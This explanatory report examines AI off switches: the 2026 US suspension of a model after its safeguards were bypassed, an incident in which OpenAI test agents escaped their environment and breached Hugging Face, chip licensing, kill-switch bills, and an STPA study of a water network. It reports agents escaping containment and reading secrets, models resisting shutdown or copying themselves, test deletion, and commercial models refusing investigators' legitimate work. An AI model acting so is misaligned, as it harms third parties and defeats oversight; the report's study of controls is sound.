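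The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of about 18 days. Customers who used Fable 5 through outside cloud services had to wait for those services to restore it.

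Anthropic trained an additional filter for Fable 5's return. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the original safeguards. Anthropic says the new filter blocks their technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models.

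Whether the original fault justified the order is still disputed. Anthropic says the researchers got the model to find some software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, including a small one of its own and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could still get from other models whatever they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in getting its product back.

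Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic says that researchers from that same centre consider both the company's old and new safeguards extremely strong. Outsiders can't judge who was right without seeing the government's evaluation, and the letter didn't explain the government's reasons.

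### Agents on other companies' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the environment in which the company was testing them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI could have stopped its own test at any time at little cost, but took weeks to recognise that it needed to. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

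- **Late May.** A team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff looked into it and decided that the test could continue.
- **5 July.** After an internal service failed, OpenAI opened a security investigation. It removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests.
- **11 to 13 July.** The agents were active inside Hugging Face.
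- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- **19 July.** Another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs. The next day it connected them to Hugging Face.

OpenAI began stopping the runs 22 days after the June alert and six days after the last agent action that Hugging Face could recover. The leaders handling the July investigation didn't know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI restarted before anyone understood what had gone wrong, as the refinery had in the Triton case.

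Besides stopping the runs, OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible and paused some training of its newest models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Axios reported that the agents had read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets on OpenAI's own systems. A stolen password still works after the agent that copied it has stopped, so the company has to replace it. Hugging Face replaced its affected credentials, rebuilt the machines that the agents had entered and checked its published software for tampering. It also advised its users, who had nothing to do with the test, to change their access tokens.

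The investigators at Hugging Face needed AI themselves to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused to read the attack data because the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. If a government had shut down every AI service to stop the agents, it would also have taken away tools that defenders needed.

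OpenAI has since required staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the default was to continue unless staff found a reason to stop. The new rule suits an internal test, which loses only some research time if the alarm is false, but it would be a poor one for a model running a hospital's systems.

Thirty minutes is also a long time for software. Hugging Face's later timeline covers about 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days, or roughly 80 every half hour on average. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases, which would make it more like the trips in a chemical plant.

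In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance that tells organisations to stop an agent's processes and also cut its links to other systems. Suppose a company uses an agent to order spare parts. Ending the program stops new decisions, but an order the agent has already placed will still arrive, a task it scheduled for midnight may still run, and another agent may be acting on its last message. To stop all this, staff have to cancel the agent's credentials, block its network connections and tell the supplier. They can do this quickly only if they already have a list of everything the agent can reach.

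Cutting the links can also cause harm, for example if an agent has taken money from one account and not yet paid it into another. For routine stops, it makes sense to let the agent finish or reverse what it has started, as in a category 1 stop. If staff think the agent is hostile, they can't trust it to do that, so they would do better to cut the links first and repair the accounts later.

### What a worldwide halt would require

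Hugging Face could at least list the machines it had to rebuild. If a model spreads beyond the companies that keep such lists, or someone downloads it and runs it privately, stopping it requires finding the hardware it runs on.

Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders believe that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. Their paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) sets out what governments would need in order to stop such development together. Much of it concerns chips, because training and running the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised ones. Governments would need to:

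- track where the chips are, through sales records and inspections;
- monitor the factories that make more of them;
- monitor what the chips in known data centres are doing;
- keep models and the research behind them from spreading.

If rival countries agreed to a halt, the shutdown would also have to be verified, because each government would want evidence that the others' chips were off. Inspectors could check a data centre's electricity supply, seal its equipment or remove the chips.

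Large training runs are the easiest target because they use thousands of chips together and a great deal of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. Running a finished model takes far less of both. If the world had a million suitable chips and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 10,000 might be too few or too scattered to train a leading model. But if one copy of an existing model needed eight chips, those 10,000 could run 1,250 copies. A register covering 99% of chips might therefore prevent a new dangerous model from being trained but fail to stop one that had already spread.

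### Chips that need a renewed licence

A chip that stops by itself wouldn't have to be found. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed something close to this in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The manufacturer would build a security module into each AI chip, and the module would check for a valid licence:

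1. An authority issues a digitally signed licence that lasts for a limited time.
2. The module checks the signature and the expiry date, and checks that the chip is running approved software.
3. If the licence expires without renewal, the module stops the chip or slows it down.

This is fail-safe in the same way as a lift brake. The authority only has to withhold the next licence, so it doesn't need to send a command to a hidden data centre. CNAS points out that phones and data-centre chips already contain much of the technology, for example to block unauthorised software. But it would need to be much more secure, since the owner of a smuggled chip can spend months trying to defeat the module in private.

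The length of the licence determines how fast the switch works. If chips renew at different times and each licence lasts 30 days, half the chips will still be running 15 days after renewals stop. With one-hour licences, all of them would stop within an hour, but an hour-long failure of the licensing service would also stop every chip in the world. Monthly licences are useful against smuggling but almost useless in an emergency. Hourly licences would make hospitals and power companies that use AI depend on one more remote service, though a gradual expiry would at least avoid a sudden drop in demand on the grid.

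Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposed such switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), arguing that they would help hackers and hostile governments. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position because it sells chips abroad and wants foreign buyers to trust them. But a remote disabling function did stop solar inverters from working during a commercial dispute in 2024, and someone who stole the licensing authority's signing keys could cause more disruption. CNAS says its design needs no secret back door, which answers part of the objection, but foreign buyers would still have to trust whoever issues the licences.

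### Last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND considered three options governments could use if a hostile AI had spread around the world and none of these preparations existed.

Governments could detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. This would also wreck power grids and communications, and another nuclear power might mistake it for an attack. Nuclear power stations would lose their outside electricity and depend on backup generators for cooling, as Fukushima Daiichi did. Shielded data centres might keep working even if nearby hospitals lost power.

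Governments could try to shut down the internet, but it has no single switch, since thousands of organisations run parts of it and the network is built to route around failures. A shutdown would also cut the links that governments need to coordinate their response, and would leave existing copies of an AI system running wherever they had power.

Or they could release other software to hunt down the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. This does the least physical damage, but the new software would have to be capable enough to win and still obey its makers, who would then have a second powerful system to control.

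Vermeer found that such measures might not work and could cause enormous damage. His paper analyses scenarios, and nobody can test these options at full scale. But the difficulties he describes don't depend on fine details of how an AI would behave, and they are a good reason to find better options in advance.

### Building the switch before an emergency

Advocates' strongest argument for a wider off switch is that governments would have to prepare it before an emergency. They can't design a new chip, agree on inspections and train inspectors within a few days. Advocates therefore want governments to have the capacity to halt AI ready in advance, even if they never use it. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can support that as a form of insurance.

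Growth in chip sales strengthens the argument. If sales double every year, half of all chips ever sold are less than a year old, and three-quarters are less than two years old. A rule requiring licensing modules in new chips would then cover three-quarters of all chips ever sold after two years. If governments waited two years to adopt it, they would start with four times as many unlicensed chips.

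In some tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. This is another reason to put the switch somewhere the model can't reach, such as in hardware, rather than rely on an instruction the model has to follow.

The hardest objection to answer is that no company can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Licensed chips would allow control over some of those copies, but not the ones on older hardware. Governments could restrict new releases instead, but investigators like those at Hugging Face would then lose access to newer models that no provider can switch off or restrict. A complete off switch probably isn't available for models that have already been published.

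Jurisdiction also limits the off switch. The American order cut off customers in Britain overnight, but it couldn't have withdrawn the Moonshot model that produced the same demonstration. An order that only one country enforces may send customers elsewhere. Each such order also gives other countries a reason to build AI that Washington can't turn off. MIRI's researchers want an international agreement for this reason, but the major powers would have to accept inspections they have little desire to accept today.

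Any broad stop would be more harmful because essential services rely on AI. Mondaq advises businesses to use older models where they can, since governments are less likely to withdraw them, and to have another provider or a manual method ready. This is sensible preparation for losing one model, but it offers less protection if a government halts all the leading providers together, because many customers would have chosen one of them as the backup for another. Exempting hospitals and power companies would keep them running, but it might also leave the dangerous model running there.

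A shutdown power could also be abused. The June order came after months of conflict between Anthropic and the government. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's preferred contract terms. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its model was. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order. But he said the order hadn't needed the review by other departments that normally precedes a licensing decision, and that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal".

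A motive is hard to prove, so it is safer to design a switch that one official can't misuse. Chemical plants often use three sensors and shut down when two of them detect a dangerous condition, so a single faulty sensor can neither shut the plant nor keep it running. An AI stop could similarly need approval from two of three independent bodies, with a deadline for a court to review it. The extra approval would take time, perhaps more than a fast-moving incident allows, so one person might need the authority to order a short stop first.

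Anthropic complied with the order but objected to how the government had made it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Export controls let Lutnick act on a Friday afternoon, but they provided no public test for when a model should be switched off or restored. The AI Kill Switch Act is one attempt to write a law for such shutdowns.

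## Laws and bills that require an off switch for AI

In June 2026 the US government used an export law to get Claude Fable 5 switched off, because Congress had never passed a law for shutting down AI models. Six weeks later Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and that officials would not get their own off button or access to the company's servers.

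A law requiring an off switch for AI can regulate the developer, which can stop a model for every customer at once but may not know what they use it for. It can instead regulate the operator of a power grid or gas network, who knows the equipment but can stop the model only in one place. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tried both approaches, and some British politicians want to regulate the data centres that run the models.

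### Who has to be able to stop what

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button, or a similar procedure, that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign the oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

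High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act include AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It isn't clear how much this covers. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure would endanger people or property, which seems to cover a model that sets the pressure in a gas network. But its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. On that reading, AI that runs the network could fall outside Article 14, although it would be harder to stop safely than a monitor. The duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for infrastructure until 2 December 2027.

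In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Before training a model at a cost of more than $100 million, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions under the developer's control. The requirement didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded, which the developer couldn't have stopped.

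Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. R Street Institute's *California's AI contradiction* agrees that context matters but argues that Newsom ignored it in his 2026 executive order N-5-26. According to the institute, the order holds a tool that summarises meeting notes to the same standards as one that attempts predictive policing. Context also matters for an off switch, because stopping a model can be dangerous in a power station even if stopping the same model in an office is harmless.

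The AI Kill Switch Act also sets a $100 million threshold, based on the market price of the computing power that went into the system. Under a second test, the company must offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DHS would update both definitions every year.

A new company would have no revenue from the year before, so it would not meet the revenue test, and its first model could operate for months without a legally required off switch, however capable it was. The bill would probably cover an established company's new models, because the duties apply to any qualifying technology that a covered company has.

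The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop the model from computing answers, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. It doesn't explain how shutting the technology down differs from stopping the model from computing answers. It also doesn't list the steps needed to deal with an AI agent that has already reached other companies' systems, such as cancelling its credentials and scheduled tasks.

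Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the state's power to restrict the use of computers, but it also regulates operators that use AI to control critical infrastructure. An early draft would have required them to be able to disable the AI and return to human control. The legislature dropped that requirement, and the enacted law requires operators to write a risk management policy, which they can do after the AI is already running. A good policy would include a way to switch the AI off, but the law doesn't require it to.

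In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. Under his clause, set out in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), ministers could order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system it runs, and data centres would have to install any equipment needed to comply. Eleven other MPs sponsored the clause, including Conservatives, a member of Plaid Cymru and an independent. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in another amendment, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

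Sobel's clause leaves the technical details to later regulations, which would have to cover a data centre's backup generators as well as its grid connection. Sobel told the Commons that having data centres in Britain lets the government regulate them, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the official record of the debate on 16 June. But many of the models that British customers use run abroad, where a British minister would have little power to close the premises.

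### Who may order a stop

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wants every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. Under his AI Emergency Button Act, companies would decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is mostly about audits of AI developers, but it would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

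| Text | Who decides | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | Nothing specific |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Left to the developer's judgement |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | A "covered incident" |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | The company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
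| Sobel's clause | A British secretary of state | AI has helped to compromise a network or computer system, with a catastrophic risk |

Leaving the shutdown decision to the company prevents a government from using it to punish a company it dislikes, and lets the people who know the system best decide. But those people have commercial reasons to keep the system running, and they can misjudge a warning, as OpenAI's staff did when they let their test continue in June 2026.

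Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order to a company. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If DHS did not reply within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

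A petition doesn't suspend the order, which makes sense because a dangerous model shouldn't keep running during the appeal. But the bill doesn't specify when an order expires or what the company has to fix before restarting the model. Anthropic's customers waited 18 days in June without knowing either. The bill also lets only the company appeal, not a customer such as a factory that has lost the service.

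Sobel's clause has stronger checks in some respects. Ministers would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. If ministers stepped in to enforce the rules, for example by closing a building, the High Court could cancel those measures or award compensation, which the American bill doesn't offer. The clause doesn't extend these remedies to the shutdown order itself, though an operator could probably still challenge the order through ordinary judicial review.

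The AI Kill Switch Act would allow civil penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company at the bill's revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so it could hardly afford to ignore an order. A company with $20 billion a year in AI revenue earns about $55 million a day and could pay the fine out of its sales. DHS could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order. For the largest companies, court enforcement is probably a more serious threat than the fine.

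### What counts as an emergency

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS could issue an emergency order only after finding that a covered incident had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- the sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the AI down, or interference with one;
- unintended behaviour by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the AI hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
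- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the second kind of covered incident requires a minimum level of harm, and the fourth is very broad. If a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug and the agent deletes the test that detected it, the agent is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. DHS would have no reason to shut down a model over that, and any order it issued would have to be proportionate. But the company would still have to report every covered incident within 15 days, and a model with millions of users might produce so many minor incidents that officials would miss the report of a serious one.

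The list is also narrow because it covers AI that acts against people's intentions, not people who misuse AI. The June order followed the discovery that researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. No disaster had occurred, and the model hadn't resisted anyone. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the press release for the bill, presents it as a response to that case and to the July break-in at Hugging Face. But the list probably wouldn't cover the June case unless DHS treated helping with a forbidden request as an unintended goal.

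The July case is also uncertain because a covered incident has to occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside an OpenAI test, with a model the company hadn't released.

DHS could reasonably answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exemption ended when OpenAI's agents left that environment and reached another company's computers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the agents were still taking part in its evaluation. A court might have to settle the question while the model was switched off.

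The gap may be due to timing. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the drafters probably weren't thinking of a test that escaped. They could fix this by adding a sentence that ends the exemption as soon as a test affects anyone else's systems.

Even with that change, an emergency order would have come too late. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, so its report to DHS would have been due in early August, about two weeks after OpenAI began stopping the agents. The reporting duty might help other companies learn from such a case. DHS could order a stop sooner if it heard from the victim first.

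Sobel's clause probably wouldn't have covered the July incident either, because it applies to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, and the model hadn't been released. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering it, because the commerce secretary could act on a company's development work before any harm occurred. But an official would still have to know about the danger, and in July even the company didn't know about it.

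### What happens to the services that depend on it

SB 1047 required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, where appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but did not require it to prevent the disruption. The developer might not have known about the risk, since a power company can use a model through another firm's software without the developer hearing of it.

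The AI Kill Switch Act has a more detailed plan, a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in which the response depends on how serious and immediate the danger is. The company could slow the model down, limit its computing power or disable one ability, such as writing code, before suspending or shutting down the whole system. It could also move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This fallback is the closest any of these bills comes to the engineers' practice of having a trusted controller ready.

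However, DHS would only have to *consider* requiring these gentler measures. The four abilities that a company must have are mostly blunt, and switching customers to a backup isn't among them. Lieu's press release overstates the text by describing the graduated framework as something the bill would establish. DHS would have to write its rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Designing a backup for thousands of different customers would take much longer than ordering companies to build an off switch, so DHS might well put off the backup.

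After an order, the company would have to notify operators and users as soon as it could, "to the extent practicable," and tell them how the order might affect them. The bill doesn't require any warning before the model stops, which is understandable if officials fear that someone will interfere with the shutdown. But even ten minutes' notice could be enough for a hospital to finish a task and call in extra staff. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) noted that the bill raises concerns about business continuity.

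The bill doesn't require hospitals or power companies to have their own fallback. A developer can keep an older model running, but it can't train a hospital's staff to work without a model. The EU's approach is better on this point because it requires a safe state for the system people use. The designer of a safety monitor for a water network, for example, has to decide in advance what the monitor will do when someone presses stop. But the rule applies to one system at a time, so a developer that shut down a model used in thousands of systems would depend on every designer having chosen well.

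Sobel's clause doesn't mention backups or dependent services, although it is aimed partly at AI that essential services use. It defines a catastrophic risk to include large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, which closing a large data centre could itself cause. A minister would have to quickly compare the harm from the AI with the harm from a shutdown, and the clause wouldn't require anyone to estimate the latter beforehand.

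Another amendment in the same Commons debate would have reduced dependence on any single supplier. The MP who chairs Parliament's national security committee proposed limiting how many customers in one sector a company could manage technology for. It would have capped the number at the point beyond which the company's failure would be likely to cause significant disruption in the UK. This resembles the Texas cap on how much electricity demand a single disturbance may remove, and it would also make a deliberate shutdown less harmful. But some customers would have to find a new supplier, perhaps a worse one. The amendment applied to companies that manage IT systems, so it might not have covered AI developers.

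MPs in that debate also worried about off switches controlled from abroad. The committee chair said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited the American order against Fable 5 as a reason to worry about relying on foreign suppliers. ITPro argued that British companies needed both an AI kill switch and less dependence on foreign technology. Sobel's power would let a British minister stop AI in a British data centre, but it couldn't keep a service running if the US government had ordered its developer to stop.

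### Testing the switch

Sobel's clause has the most thorough testing requirements of all these texts. Data centres would have to hold regular emergency exercises to check that they could receive a shutdown order safely and carry it out. They would also need secure communication channels with the government, so that staff could tell a real order from a forged one. After a shutdown, a data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming work. That rule would guard against premature restarts like those at OpenAI and the refinery in the Triton case, but it could also keep innocent customers offline for weeks if the cause was hard to find.

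The AI Kill Switch Act does not require drills, although DHS could require them in its rules. After an emergency order, officials would check a company's compliance through an audit, remote data or a site inspection. But without drills, a shutdown command could stop working long before anyone needed it and go unnoticed, as can happen with a shutdown valve in an industrial plant.

The bill would also give DHS 90 days to require the off switch but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a model down, so companies might have to build the switch before seeing the government's advice. A company that fixed a technical defect within 30 days of finding it wouldn't be in violation. That encourages companies to look for faults, but a powerful model could legally run for a month after its owner discovered that the off switch didn't work.

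Customers might never hear about such a fault, because the bill exempts non-public information that companies submit to DHS from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy is sensible, since details of a shutdown system would help anyone trying to disable it. But a power company deciding how much to rely on a model has good reason to want to know at least whether the model's off switch passed a test.

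A realistic drill, such as switching off a developer's main model for an hour, would itself disrupt customers. The developer could instead stop the model on a small share of its servers or move a few willing customers to the backup. Such drills would test the commands and the staff, but not what happens when every customer turns to the backup at once.

### Supporters and opponents

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, including financial transactions and control of transport, and that the government needs clear authority to stop models that go wrong. Moran calls it a matter of stewardship. Their press release cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI down. That result doesn't show how people would feel about a particular shutdown that interrupted their bank or hospital.

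Some supporters say the bill would help the industry. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers with reliable shutdown systems to release products sooner and win customers in riskier fields. That may be true if the company controls the switch, but customers may be less pleased if a government official can order the company to use it, especially foreign customers who remember what happened in June.

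Others see the bill as a first step. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group, says more work is needed on the risk that superintelligent AI will cause human extinction. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, points to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers. Under the bill, those episodes wouldn't count as incidents, because they occurred in structured tests.

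Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, opposed Kennedy's bill, arguing that AI will be everywhere in the economy. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI first, but Kennedy said another study would only cause delay.

Paul's objection is weaker against Lieu's bill, whose thresholds exclude most medical software companies. But the bill does cover a company that operates a system built on somebody else's model, if the company earns enough from that system. Even a company below the thresholds could lose its prescription checker if the developer of the underlying model had to shut that model down.

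WLRN reports that President Trump called the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world a "hoax", and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation can't be rushed.

Neither kill-switch bill has passed. Kennedy tried to pass his bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Paul objected on 16 September. On 26 November, Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

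Its chances may improve after that. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will have at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House Democrats have also elected Lieu to their fourth-highest leadership post. But Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear what Democrats will do about AI, and that the states may move faster than Congress.

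Lawmakers disagree about whether states should be allowed to pass stricter laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding certain obligations for AI developers, including on audits and incident reports. In November Trahan outlined a version that would allow more protective state laws, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as the maximum. If federal law allows stricter state laws, California could revive the shutdown duty that Newsom vetoed, and other states could write their own. A developer might then have to meet several definitions of a full shutdown for the same model.

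## Analysing a stop command before it is needed: an AI-run water network

A law can require an off switch, but engineers still have to work out what using it would do at a particular site and time. This section uses the water supply of a fictional small town as an example, with invented figures.

Pumps lift treated water to a tank on a hill, and it flows down from there to homes, a hospital and fire hydrants. An AI plans when the pumps run and how far each valve opens, scheduling pumping for when electricity is cheap to save money. Local controllers, small computers at the pumping stations, carry out the plan by starting motors and turning valves. An operator in the control room can turn a switch to disable the AI, which stays off until the operator turns the switch back.

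The designers haven't yet decided what the local controllers should do while the AI is off, or when the operator should use the switch.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds it. It is based on the systems engineer Nancy Leveson's view that accidents can happen even when no part is broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

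The first step is to list the losses that people want to avoid. In the town these are illness or injury, a hospital or fire crew without water, and burst pipes. The analysts then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. A house fire isn't a hazard in this sense, because the water company can't control it, but an empty tank is. The town has three hazards:

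- **H1.** The tank holds too little water to supply the town.
- **H2.** The pressure in a pipe is too high or too low.
- **H3.** Dirty water gets into the network.

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the tank must always hold enough water to supply the town".

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom. The operator is at the top, followed by the AI, the local controllers, and the pumps and valves. Commands go down the diagram and information comes back up. Each controller, human or machine, acts on a "process model", its picture of the equipment below it.

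Drawing the diagram can be enough to reveal a mistake. In this town, the operator can see the tank's level only on the AI's display, so disabling the AI would also hide the reading the operator needs most.

In the third step, the analysts look for circumstances in which each command would lead to a hazard. In the fourth, they work out why that might happen. Their answers become further constraints on the design.

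### When no part has failed

Fault tree analysis, an older method, starts with an accident and works back through the failures that could cause it. The town's tank might run dry if the main pipe burst, or if both pumps failed. If each pump is out of service one day in 100, and the two fail independently, both are out one day in 10,000. An engineer can weigh that figure against the price of a third pump.

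Now suppose that both pumps work and the AI plans to start them at midnight, when electricity gets cheaper. The operator disables the AI at 11 p.m., so the local controllers never receive the start command they are waiting for, and the tank runs dry. Because nothing has broken, a fault tree of broken parts would probably not include this case.

Leveson and Thomas describe a real case from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the parked cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device was an automatic off switch that worked as its designers intended, but they hadn't considered what it would do on a ferry.

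According to the handbook, in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and many more scenarios, and it cost much less. But Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, and for some comparisons they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops. Their criticism of fault trees is easier to accept than their claim that STPA always does better, because anyone can check the criticism against cases like the ferries.

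### Four ways to get "disable the AI" wrong

STPA recognises four types of unsafe control action. For the operator's switch, they could look like this:

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The AI is draining the tank because of a bad forecast, and the operator leaves it on | H1 |
| Given when it causes harm | The operator disables the AI when the tank is low, the pumps are off and nobody is ready to start them | H1 |
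| Too early, too late or out of order | The operator disables the AI after it has closed the hospital's old supply line but before it has opened the new one | H2 |
| Ended too soon or applied too long | The operator turns the AI back on before anyone has corrected the forecast, or leaves it off until an exhausted crew misses a falling tank | H1 |

Each entry has to state the circumstances in which disabling the AI could cause harm, since disabling it is harmless most of the time. Analysts keep an entry on the list even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard might fail when it is needed.

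The handbook analyses a similar command, which an airliner's crew uses to switch off the computer that controls the wheel brakes. It marks the fourth type as not applicable because "power off" is a single command with no duration. Analysts consider the danger of the computer staying off too long when they examine "power on". But the town's switch has to stay in position, so the fourth type applies to it directly.

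Stopping too early can destroy a machine. In the handbook's account of the Mars Polar Lander, the spacecraft's legs produced a false signal as they unfolded. The software treated this as a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

The first two types of mistake make it hard to write a simple rule for the operator. "If in doubt, disable the AI" would prevent the first but make the second more likely. A better rule has to account for how long the town can manage after the AI stops.

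### How long the tank lasts

The takeover time is the time that people or a backup controller need to gain control after the AI stops. The tank limits how long they can take:

time available = usable water in the tank / net outflow

The net outflow is what the town uses minus what the pumps add. If the net outflow is 500 m³ per hour, the operator has one hour before a tank holding 500 m³ is empty, or twenty hours if the tank holds 10,000 m³.

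Suppose the operator needs 10 minutes to confirm the problem, a technician needs 45 minutes to drive to the pumps, and starting them by hand takes another 25. That makes 80 minutes, so a tank holding 500 m³ would run dry 20 minutes before the pumps started. The town needs at least 667 m³ in the tank to cover those 80 minutes. If a fire or a hot evening doubled the net outflow, the town would need 1,333 m³.

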